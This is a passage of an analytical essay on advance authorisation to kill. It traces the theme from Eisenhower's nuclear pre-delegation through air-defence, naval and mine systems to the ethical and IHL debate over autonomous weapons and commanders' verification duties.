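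Eisenhower raised this weakness himself at a White House meeting in December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He asked whether, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major attack. He said the possible conditions were infinitely varied. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the paper under discussion set out only principles and that each commander would receive separate instructions for such contingencies. That was a fair answer about the carrier, but if conditions vary infinitely, as Eisenhower argued, even longer instructions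 could not cover them all. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study.

Eisenhower's successors had different worries but also kept the instructions. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President Kennedy, warned him about "decisions-in-advance" that might let a subordinate who could not reach him start a thermonuclear war in response to a substantial Russian military action. Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban missile crisis. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to retaliate. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were basically the same as Eisenhower's. Presumably he had found no better way to prepare for the president's death. No commander ever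 used the authority, but none ever faced the conditions for it, so we can learn little from the episode about how well they would have judged.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence crews receive their advance permission in a much shorter form, as one of three settings. Their commander chooses the setting, can vary it by area and can change it by radio. On *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. On *weapons tight*, it may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile. On *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly.

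In practice, weapons tight and weapons free differ in how a crew may treat an aircraft it cannot identify. Suppose radar shows an aircraft flying towards the battery with its transponder silent. It could be an enemy bomber, a friendly fighter with battle damage or an airliner off course. Under weapons free the crew may shoot it down. Under weapons tight they must find out more first, and the battery could be destroyed while they do. A commander can reasonably choose free if he has cleared the sky of friendly and civilian traffic, but tight is the obvious choice if his own air force is flying through the sector.

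In American practice, the area air defence commander directs these settings. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* treats self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, so a unit on weapons hold still has standing permission to fire in self-defence. The doctrine also urges great caution in using autonomous combat identification for air defence, because of the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

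A battery crew has less to decide than Eisenhower's commanders, who had to judge whether a major attack was under way. The crew only has to compare one aircraft with a standard someone else has chosen. Still, the setting allows the crew to fire without requiring it, and an operator who sees a suspicious track turn on to a civil air route can wait. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator steps in first, and a wrong identification can be enough to kill, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

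### Ships that defend themselves

A sea-skimming missile that crosses the horizon 25 km from a ship at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 83 seconds, or about 28 at three times that speed. Navies let machines do the firing because in that time a crew has to detect the missile, identify it, choose a weapon and fire early enough to try again after a miss, possibly against a dozen missiles at once.

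The American Aegis system links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. In its automatic modes it follows rules that the crew prepares and the captain approves. A rule might cover any contact that flies below 50 metres, closes on the ship faster than 250 metres a second, and does not answer an electronic request to identify itself. When a contact meets every part of an active rule, the system can engage it without further approval. Phalanx, the last line of defence, does the same at close range with a gun. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

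The crew can override the system, and CNAS notes that Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. This supervision is of doubtful value in a 28-second engagement. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) concludes that the human decisions that matter come earlier, when people choose the rules, position the weapon and decide when to switch it on. He reports that states have long accepted this kind of autonomy, despite well-known accidents that killed friendly forces and civilians.

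People do not always make better decisions when they decide at the moment of firing. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to commanders being overloaded by several simultaneous threats, and suggests that better automated combining and processing of data might have prevented it. This is a stronger argument for giving crews clearer information than for automatic fire, because a system set to engage any aircraft that ignored radio warnings and kept approaching would have killed the same passengers.

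The captain's advance decision is defensible because he has to foresee so little. Hardly anything civilian flies at a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. The captain is on board, sees what else is in the area, and can keep the automatic mode off until an attack is likely.

### Mines

When somebody steps on a landmine, nobody decides at that moment whether it should explode. The designer chose the weight that sets it off, and a soldier chose where to bury it, perhaps years earlier. Because the trigger is purely physical, a child carrying firewood can set it off just as an infantryman can.

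Naval mines can be more discriminating. The US Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, and when it detected a hostile submarine, the capsule released the torpedo to attack it. CNAS considers the risk of a mistake to have been extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and allied submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. Deveraux adds that CAPTOR guarded the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain against Soviet submarines.

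Experts disagree about whether mines count as autonomous weapons. Deveraux cites T. X. Hammes, a writer on future warfare, who calls them "essentially autonomous" because they kill without a further human decision. Paul Scharre, who wrote a standard book on autonomous weapons, replies that mines cannot manoeuvre or search for targets and have few ways of "deciding" whether to go off. The American directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover mines. Under the definition used here, there is a strong case that CAPTOR was an autonomous weapon because, unlike a pressure mine, which identifies nothing, it classified what it heard before attacking.

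Deveraux treats mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons, because armed forces accepted them on the basis of human decisions made beforehand. But mines also show how advance permission can go wrong. The soldier who buries a mine cannot withdraw permission by radio, and that permission can outlast the war. States have treated this as a defect. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of whoever laid them losing control of them, which in effect set a time limit on the permission. Most states have since given up anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. Governments remained most willing to accept mines like CAPTOR, which responded only to a narrow range of targets and were laid where the wrong victim was unlikely to appear.

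### The advance control directive

Captains and mine-layers could usually keep their conditions short. An autonomous weapon operating out of contact in more varied surroundings needs a much fuller record of the decisions made beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes setting these out in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what doctors may do to them once they can no longer decide for themselves.

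The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. Simulations would slow down very fast engagements until people could follow each decision, and speed up long patrols in which almost nothing happens. The directive would then describe:

- the system, including its sensors, range and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other circumstances it depends on
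- the types of mission and the parameters the commander authorises
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for functions the manufacturer designed, and who for behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged system
- the records the system must keep for review afterwards

Devitt argues that if a weapon is justified, it ought to have such a directive, but she does not argue that any particular weapon is justified. The commander who signs the directive would need intimate knowledge of the system, while more senior officers would need a summary of its main decision points and limits. She adds that if staff give the commander partial information to suit their own agenda, the commander has not really made the decision and cannot bear moral responsibility for it.

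The directive would govern the system for a specified period in which humans cannot reach it. When contact resumed, the system would pass its records to the commander. Duration probably deserves its own heading in Devitt's list, although it would fit under the mission parameters. Eisenhower's instructions are a useful model because the authority ended as soon as a commander could speak to the president again. For a weapon, permission should also lapse if one of the circumstances in the directive stops being true. If the commander approved a mission on the assurance that the weapon's camera would work, the mission should end if the camera breaks, even with an hour left.

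Medical advance directives are a model for permission to fire given in advance, but their record is also a warning. Patients began to use them in the 1970s, and Devitt reports extensive evidence that they fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients. Clinical conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover the combinations of illness and treatment that actually arise. She says anyone planning to send autonomous systems into a confusing war should take this evidence seriously. She responds that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions for which planning may be feasible, and will not change their minds. The second difference is also a drawback, because a machine may keep following instructions that fit the situation badly. When a patient's directive fits badly, a doctor or relative can at least notice and ask what the patient would have wanted.

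A deeper problem is that a commander's directive concerns other people's lives. A patient's directive has authority because she is deciding about her own body, even if she chooses badly. A commander decides about enemy soldiers and nearby civilians, none of whom agreed to anything. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk by signing, and answers that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been party to something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the people the weapon may harm still have not consented. Patients also first used directives to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. The nearest military equivalent is a list of things a weapon must never do, whereas the controversial part of Devitt's directive authorises it to kill.

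So the analogy cannot explain why a commander is entitled to give the permission. That authority has to come from the chain of command and IHL, as it would for an ordinary bombing order. The directive is more useful as a procedure, because it requires someone to decide in good time, with proper information, and leaves a document that investigators can compare with what happened.

### How an autonomous weapon differs from its precedents

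Deveraux argues from this history that American forces have long handed part of the decision to kill to machines, so policy should concentrate on what people decide before launch. He is right that the important decisions are made then. But the older permissions worked under much tighter conditions, so they don't show that a commander can decide as safely in advance about a weapon that searches for its targets over a wide area.

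The target class may be far broader. CAPTOR listened for submarines, and a ship's automatic rule can describe something that is almost certainly a missile. One of Deveraux's examples of future missions is a group of loitering munitions watching an enemy supply route, with permission to attack when three or more vehicles appear together. Relief lorries would meet that condition, and so would three families leaving a town by car. Air-defence radars, the target class in the six-munition mission, are much easier to describe in advance.

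A commander can know less about the place a weapon will strike if the weapon is mobile. Ships' guns fire at things that approach the ship, and a mine stays at a spot someone chose, where the army can put up a fence and a warning sign. A loitering munition may strike anywhere in its assigned area, including places no one on the staff has examined, and there are no signs to warn the people there.

Duration multiplies the effect of area. The radar mission covers 100 square kilometres for two hours, or 200 square-kilometre-hours. If the commander doubles each side of the box and the time, the figure rises to 1,600, so there is eight times as much opportunity for something he did not foresee to come within the weapon's reach. Mines stay active for longer than either mission, and loitering munitions may be an improvement on them. Deveraux describes an aerial minefield of these munitions that its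 operators could switch off to let neutral traffic through, and that would leave no buried explosives behind. However, he would also let it keep operating autonomously when communications were degraded and nobody could switch it off.

The surroundings may also change after the commander has given permission. An air-defence commander who has put his batteries on weapons free over an empty sector can radio the crews to switch to weapons tight if aid flights begin. If he has sent munitions into a valley he believed to be empty and an aid convoy enters it, he can restrict them only if the radio link still works and somebody has told him about the convoy.

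## Whether a machine can be given authority to kill

An air-defence commander who puts a battery on weapons free gives authority to its crew. When he sends munitions into a valley to look for radars, it is less clear that he has given authority to anyone. Officers, engineers and campaigners all talk about delegating the decision to the weapon. The conceptual argument against this is that a machine cannot hold authority, so a commander who launches it has simply used a tool. The moral argument is that a person must deliberate before killing someone, so a commander may not leave the decision to a machine. Defenders of autonomous weapons often rely on the conceptual argument, while most people who make the moral argument want to ban or restrict the weapons.

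### The argument that a weapon cannot be a delegate

The conceptual argument takes its idea of a delegate from the chain of command:

1. A subordinate can hold delegated authority only if he can accept its limits, answer for how he uses it and refuse an unlawful order.
2. A machine can do none of these things in the sense required.
3. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon therefore delegates nothing to it. He uses a tool.

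*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) opens its reply to the weapons' critics with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who more bluntly calls it "nonsensical" to say that an operator has delegated the decision to kill to a weapon that makes no decisions.

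*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from much the same premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. Asaro writes that at every level, from the commander-in-chief to the private, a responsible human holds the authority to use force and the responsibility for it. A superior may delegate to another responsible person the duty to judge whether force is appropriate, but must then supervise that person. Autonomous weapons are not responsible agents, so a superior cannot delegate this duty to them.

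Baker and Asaro mean different things by "cannot". Baker means that delegating to a weapon is impossible, so nobody has done it. Asaro means that commanders have no right to put a machine where a responsible person should be, even though they are able to. The three steps above support only Baker's claim. To justify a ban, Asaro also has to show that a person must make the decision, which is the subject of the moral argument.

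Critics can attack the second premise on each of its three points. A munition that switches itself off at the edge of its assigned area keeps to its limits more reliably than many captains would. But a captain ordered not to cross a river understands the order and could disobey it, whereas a munition that strays across the river has malfunctioned. The difference matters when a superior has set the limit badly. A captain ordered to attack nothing within 500 metres of a hospital will probably also spare a school that has recently started taking in the wounded, because he knows what the limit is for.

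A subordinate under withheld authority must also notice which cases to refer upwards. *Robots and Respect*, by Sparrow, argues that a machine would need the same capacity for ethical deliberation to recognise a doubtful ethical question as to answer it. This claim is too strong for simple kinds of doubt, since software can measure how closely a signal matches those in its library and hold fire if the match is poor. It is more convincing for doubts that nobody anticipated, like the one about the school.

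A subordinate who answers for his conduct gives an account of it and faces consequences. A machine can record everything its sensors detected, which is better evidence than most soldiers' memories, but a superior can scrap it but not punish it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) records that the CCW expert group affirmed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Companies have legal duties although nobody can imprison them, but a company, unlike a machine, has directors who understand the duty and money that a court can take.

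The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed giving machines a kind of refusal through an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack forbidden by IHL or the rules of engagement. It might stop an attack that a frightened young soldier would carry out. Sparrow objects that it treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. The governor also has a political weakness. The armed force that gives the orders would install it and could change its settings, so it would not restrain a criminal government, though it might restrain a reckless lieutenant. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, raised the same worry in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, warning that states could use such weapons against domestic enemies. He repeated an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

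The first premise is also open to challenge. A captain too timid ever to refuse an order still holds delegated authority, so perhaps a delegate needs the ability to refuse only to be a good one. But the law treats even this captain as able to refuse, and a court can convict him for obeying a plainly criminal order.

### What engineers mean by delegation

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, accepts the idea of delegating decisions to machines. It says that autonomy results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within specific boundaries. The board distinguishes this from automation, in which a system follows rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.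 The board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

By this test, the six munitions sent after the radars are probably only automated, since each dives on any signal that matches its library. A group that identified the most important radar and kept two munitions in reserve would be closer to what the board meant.

The board's definition resembles a military grant of authority in that it includes a recipient, a decision and limits. But it does not require the recipient to be accountable or able to refuse, because the board was describing a property of systems in general. Its examples include warehouse robots and the software that card companies use to detect fraud within ten milliseconds. In this sense, a bank can delegate to software the decision to stop a suspicious payment without giving the software a post at the bank.

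The lawyer Tim McFarland's account can accommodate both views. In his 2020 book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, which Heller quotes at length, he argues that a machine's behaviour always follows from its programming, even when nobody foresaw what it would do, because people gave it either a response or a method for finding one. The machine therefore remains an instrument of its developers and the people who choose to use it. With programming, developers and commanders make in advance the decisions that an operator used to make on the spot.

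McFarland gives the example of a weapon that fires if a camera image matches one in its database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. If the probabilities are accurate, a match that only just passes will be wrong about one time in twenty. A software engineer outside the chain of command may have chosen that threshold, and so accepted that risk, years before the war.

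This is awkward for the armed forces, because a developer has no authority to use force. An engineer at a weapons company is no more entitled to decide how often an army may hit the wrong target than a rifle manufacturer is to choose the targets. The choice of 95 per cent has authority only if someone in the chain of command knows about it and adopts it.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller also quotes, argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon is not inert, since it exists to discriminate between targets and to do what a soldier would otherwise do. Sparrow notes that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe their claim that it merely carries out its user's intentions. He accepts, though, that some weapons in early development seem likely to have no agency at all, and that these arguably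 do carry out the intentions of whoever commands their use. The radar munitions are surely of this kind.

### What follows if the weapon is a tool

Much of this dispute is over the word "delegation". The Defense Science Board uses it for a munition that matches a signal and dives without further approval, and Baker does not. Everyone agrees that the munition does this, and nobody thinks that a court martial could try it. The two could settle most of their difference by agreeing that the commander has assigned the machine a function but has not given it authority.

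The classification still matters because a human delegate can make decisions his superior has left open. An air commander who authorises a squadron commander to attack radars need not decide whether a clinic beside one of them rules out an attack at noon on Thursday. The squadron commander has a duty to judge that when the time comes. A tool has no duties and makes no judgements, so if the weapon is a tool, the commander must already have made every decision that the law requires before an attack, and those decisions must still hold when the weapon strikes.

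In the radar mission, the commander must therefore be satisfied before launch that whatever gives off those emissions is a military radar. He must also be satisfied that a strike anywhere in the 100 square kilometres would not be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and that both things will stay true for two hours. If he is not, he can shrink the area, shorten the mission or set conditions under which the munitions abort. He could rely on a pilot's judgement during the mission, but he cannot rely on a munition's. People usually call the weapon a tool to defend it, but a commander who uses it as a tool has to judge more for himself than one who delegates to a captain.

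Heller argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the human who determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack has decided to kill. That human did decide on the kinds, but perhaps neither a human nor the machine decided which particular person would die. Similarly, a man who lets a tiger loose in a village is plainly to blame for what follows, but he has not delegated anything to the tiger and did not decide which villager it would kill.

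The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti agree that determinations humans make beforehand control the machine's "inner deliberation". But they conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, because they believe attackers are obliged to exercise discretion.

### The argument that a person must deliberate

The moral argument concerns these deaths that nobody in particular decided on:

1. Killing is permissible only if a person has deliberated about it.
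2. An autonomous weapon removes that deliberation.
3. Nobody may therefore delegate the decision to kill to such a weapon, however accurate it is.

Asaro separates whether a computer could make decisions to kill well enough from whether it should make them at all. He compares killing in war with a trial, where a defendant has a right to human judges who weigh the evidence and can hear an argument that the rule does not fit his case. Replacing the judges with a program would violate that right even if its verdicts were more accurate. In Asaro's view, international humanitarian law likewise gives combatants a duty to consider the lives an attack may take, which involves more than calculation. He would require a trained and accountable person, with enough time to think, to make an informed decision "in each and every use of force".

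Heyns observes in his report that most legal and moral codes assume that humans will decide whether to take life. Machines act as line judges in sport but do not decide court cases, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. He concludes that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He told the council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He adds in the report that if leaving this decision to a machine is inherently wrong, nothing else can justify the weapons, even proof that they save lives on average.

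The phrase "a human being somewhere" might describe the commander who launches the munitions, in which case the weapon would pass Heyns's test. He ruled this out in an essay three years later by requiring a human being to "decide afresh" in each instance.

The ICRC's version of the argument concerns the user's intention. An ordinary attacker chooses to strike a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner now, while the user of an autonomous weapon chooses to strike armoured vehicles that fit a technical signature, somewhere within a given number of square kilometres, over a given number of minutes or hours. The organisation said in 2018 that it could be argued that such a user is not applying his intent to each attack. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reached a more cautious conclusion than Asaro's. It found that concerns about human agency, moral responsibility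 and dignity might rule out weapons that target people, and might also limit weapons that target objects, depending on the danger to human life.

Many supporters of this argument appeal to the victim's dignity. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), say that the victim becomes a data point for machinery that has no conception of what it means to take a life. Human Rights Watch uses nearly the same words. Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners put dignity first because better technology cannot answer the objection, whereas complaints about accuracy weaken as sensors improve. Ariadna Pop's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that some states in the CCW talks have taken up the dignity argument. Sharkey (2018) counts Pop among the argument's critics, along with Dieter Birnbacher and Adam Saxton.

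### Objections from the way soldiers already kill

Asaro's comparison with a trial suits policing better than war. A court asks what the defendant did, but a soldier may shoot someone for wearing the enemy's uniform. Heller quotes a textbook that applies this even to a soldier asleep far behind the lines. The attacker doesn't have to decide whether that soldier deserves to die. Asaro could reply that the attacker must still consider whether the attack serves a military purpose and who else it might kill. That is reasonable, but a commander can consider those questions for a whole barracks at once.

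Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, stress and fatigue distort judgement, especially in danger. He says few soldiers in a firefight contemplate the meaning of taking a life, because most are trying to survive. If killing is permissible only after real deliberation, much of the ordinary killing in war has been impermissible.

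Asaro had already answered part of this in 2012. He argues that the allowances we make for people who act under duress should not become the standard. Remote control also takes soldiers out of danger, which relieves much of the pressure that makes them err, without automating the decision to fire. This answers Heller well wherever the radio link works. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, finds that moral defences of autonomous weapons are themselves too often abstract and idealised. It argues that the weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their victims, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Heller would reply that someone still activates the weapon and may feel the burden of doing so.

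Artillery crews provide a harder case, because they kill people they have never considered individually, and few people object. Heller lists several long-established tactics of this sort. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at any particular target. In reconnaissance by fire, troops shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. Artillery crews also use radar to trace incoming shells back to the enemy's guns, then fire on those guns without knowing who is standing nearby. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. Heller argues that if these are acceptable, attacking a class of targets without choosing each one cannot be wrong in itself.

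The comparison is closer for some of Heller's examples than for others. According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, place or time. A barrage leaves only the target open, since the battery commander picks the grid square and the minute, and can ask what is there now. The torpedo leaves all three open to some extent, but in water where almost nothing except submarines will attract it. The munitions in the radar mission leave all three open over a much larger area and for two hours. For Boulanin and colleagues, the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the surroundings trigger them, so the user does not know exactly what they will hit, or where, or when. Heller has shown that the ICRC's requirement is too strict if it demands an intention about each target, but he has not shown that uncertainty about place and time is harmless.

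Sparrow suggests that people who learn how much an autonomous weapon resembles a landmine may think worse of landmines. Most states have given up anti-personnel mines, so a weapon's long use by armed forces is weak evidence that using it is right.

### Whether fewer wrongful deaths would outweigh the loss

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany 2025) reports that proponents of autonomous weapons expect them eventually to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If they are right, the moral argument would forbid a weapon that saves lives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser doubt that a machine can ever act for the right reasons, but even they accept that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override that concern. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh imagines a choice between a bad human who would kill someone who does not deserve to die and a good robot that would not, and thinks most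 people would pick the robot. Heyns himself acknowledged that states might have a duty to use machines that comply better with IHL. Heller believes states would already have that duty under Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

Heller applies the same reasoning to the victims. Someone under long-range attack cannot tell whether a person or a machine launched the missile. He thinks some people might prefer to be killed by a machine, because it feels no hatred and because a human attacker who ignores pleas for mercy adds anguish to the death. Both this claim and the opposing one, that victims would rather be killed by a human, are speculation about what dying people want. The evidence for the opposing claim comes from drone strikes in Yemen, where human pilots controlled the aircraft.

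Asaro answers that if a machine can tell civilians from combatants better than a soldier can, the armed forces should give the soldier its advice and let him decide. This would provide most of the benefit in slow operations with good communications. It would not help a submarine that must stay silent, or a drone whose link the enemy has jammed. Arkin suggested that operators could supervise the machine's ethical reasoning. Sparrow similarly objects that a weapon that has to contact its operators loses its two main military advantages, speed and the ability to operate out of contact. In those cases the choice is between an autonomous weapon, a cruder weapon such as an unguided rocket, and no attack.

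Sparrow also rejects the comparison with human performance. An attacker who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. Sparrow argues that it is reasonable to expect soldiers never to target civilians deliberately or use disproportionate force, even though they often fail to meet this standard. This argument is strong against a commander who deploys a weapon he expects to break the law, but weaker when careful people have tested the weapon and chosen it because it will cause the fewest accidents, since there may be no negligence to excuse.

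Sparrow also defends the moral argument by building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, not just as part of a situation. He admits that the officer who launches the weapon might relate to the people it kills in this way, much as a missile officer does to victims she will never identify. But he argues that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Surveys find that most people feel something similar about sending a robot to kill, so Sparrow concludes that doing so is disrespectful and that this is enough to support a ban.

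The example of the corpse shows that respect can matter even when nobody suffers. It is less clear that public revulsion can matter so much when weighed against lives. Opinion about robots may also change as people get used to them, and Sparrow accepts that what counts as respect changes with convention. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two opponents of a ban, think the debate ends with a principle that one either accepts or does not. Heller says much the same about all arguments of this kind. Asaro disagrees because he thinks the principle is already implicit in IHL, whose rules presuppose human agents who interpret them. But those rules were written when only humans could apply them, so the fact that they presuppose humans does not show that their drafters meant to exclude anything else.

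### A weapon that attacks only radars

The two arguments give different results for different targets. Under the conceptual argument, the commander of the radar mission must have made all the legally required decisions in advance. This is demanding but possible, because a military radar remains a military target from one hour to the next. Sparrow lists the suppression of air defences, submarine combat and air-to-air combat as areas where military systems are relatively easy to distinguish from civilian ones. He also suggests confining autonomous weapons to a defined area.

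Surrender is less of a problem than it might seem. Some writers have proposed that troops carry a beacon to signal surrender, which Sparrow thinks is more practical for equipment than for people. A radar crew can already do something similar by switching the radar off, which leaves the munition with no signal to match unless its designers have made it store the last position. A radar wrecked by an earlier strike also stops transmitting, which protects any survivors from the next munition.

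Asaro's principle, read strictly, still rules out the munition, because people operate the radar and nobody has made an informed decision about their individual lives. The dignity argument is much weaker here, because the target profile describes radio emissions and so the munition does not sort people into those to kill and those to spare. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly, which is a fair criticism of anyone who condemns this munition for reducing people to data.

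Anyone who accepts the radar munition accepts that a commander can deliberate enough by considering a class of target within a limited place and time. They then need a reason to demand more deliberation when the targets are people. One possible reason is that a machine that targets people treats them as objects. But the radar munition kills the radar's crew without including them in its target profile at all, and it is unclear why that is more respectful.

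### A weapon that attacks people

A better reason is that a person's status can change in a second. If the commander sends six munitions into a wood to attack anyone in enemy uniform, the first strike might kill two soldiers and leave three too badly wounded to fight. IHL would then protect those three, but they would still be in uniform, so the second munition would identify them as targets.

If the commander had sent a platoon, each soldier who reached the wounded men would have had to decide whether they were still a threat. With munitions, he must decide this before launch, but he cannot, because the decision to strike again depends on the results of the first strike. So if the weapon is a tool, he has not made a required decision. The ICRC, which would prohibit weapons of this kind, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful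 attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

That objection depends on what the weapon can recognise. Heller expects machines to eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers do, and treats identifying a uniform as an object-recognition task. The system he cites sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, but still made roughly one error in nineteen. A later weapon might make far fewer errors and recognise a wounded man or raised hands as reliably as an infantryman can. Under the conceptual argument, a commander could then use it, provided that he knew how it treated such people, had good evidence that it worked in the surroundings where it would be used, and adopted its rules as his own decision.

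It would still be impermissible under the moral argument. Asaro would accept the same recognition software as an adviser to a soldier with time to think, but he would not let it start an attack alone, however well it performed. If soldiers in that wood would have shot more of the wounded than the weapon did, the argument implies that the extra deaths should be accepted so that a person considers each killing.

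## Legal judgements that commanders and operators must make themselves

No IHL treaty expressly requires a person to consider each killing. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers disagree about how many of these duties a commander can complete before launching an autonomous weapon, and how many the commander may leave to the weapon.

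The duties put the principles of distinction and proportionality into practice. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions to comply with both principles and to spare civilians more generally.

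| Duty | Article 57 | ICRC's customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | 15 |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
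| Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | 57(3) | 21 |

Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches Article 57 to rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law, so if the ICRC is right, all these duties also bind the United States and Turkey. A state outside the protocol could dispute the ICRC's reading of a particular rule. The Pentagon would find it hard to dispute the duty of verification, because its own law of war manual, as Sari notes, lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of target information among the feasible precautions.

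At the conference that negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commands could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now take a broader view. The British manual applies the duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion over how to attack. The duties therefore pass down the chain of command along with delegated authority. In the radar mission, they bind the staff who drew the box, the commander who ordered the launch and any operator who can call the munitions back.

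Most of the duties require only what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC's list of relevant factors includes the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the availability of alternatives. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still hits the wrong building has not broken the duty to verify.

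### Selecting a target and verifying it

Sari distinguishes selecting a target, which means choosing it over other possible targets, from verifying it, which means establishing from evidence that the law permits an attack on it. An attacker cannot finish verifying an object until someone or something has singled it out. For example, a finding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the vehicle ahead is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the particular vehicle.

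International judges have also looked at particular targets. When the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal tried General Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about specific targets inside the walls and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, another general, the appeals judges refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. A commander therefore cannot settle the legal status of everything in an area by marking it out on a map.

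Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker must:

- gather information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assess how reliable that information is
- decide whether the object is legally a military objective
- confirm that the object he is about to strike is the one he has checked, which Sari calls individuation

In an ordinary NATO strike, headquarters does much of the work of verifying a target from a file, sometimes weeks in advance. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it, because staff must keep reassessing the target until the attack. The operator completes the duty by positively identifying the target just before firing. When a commander launches an autonomous weapon against a class of targets, there is no particular object to identify yet. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge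 the duty at activation, and that it continues until the weapon has identified its target.

### How much of the checking the weapon does

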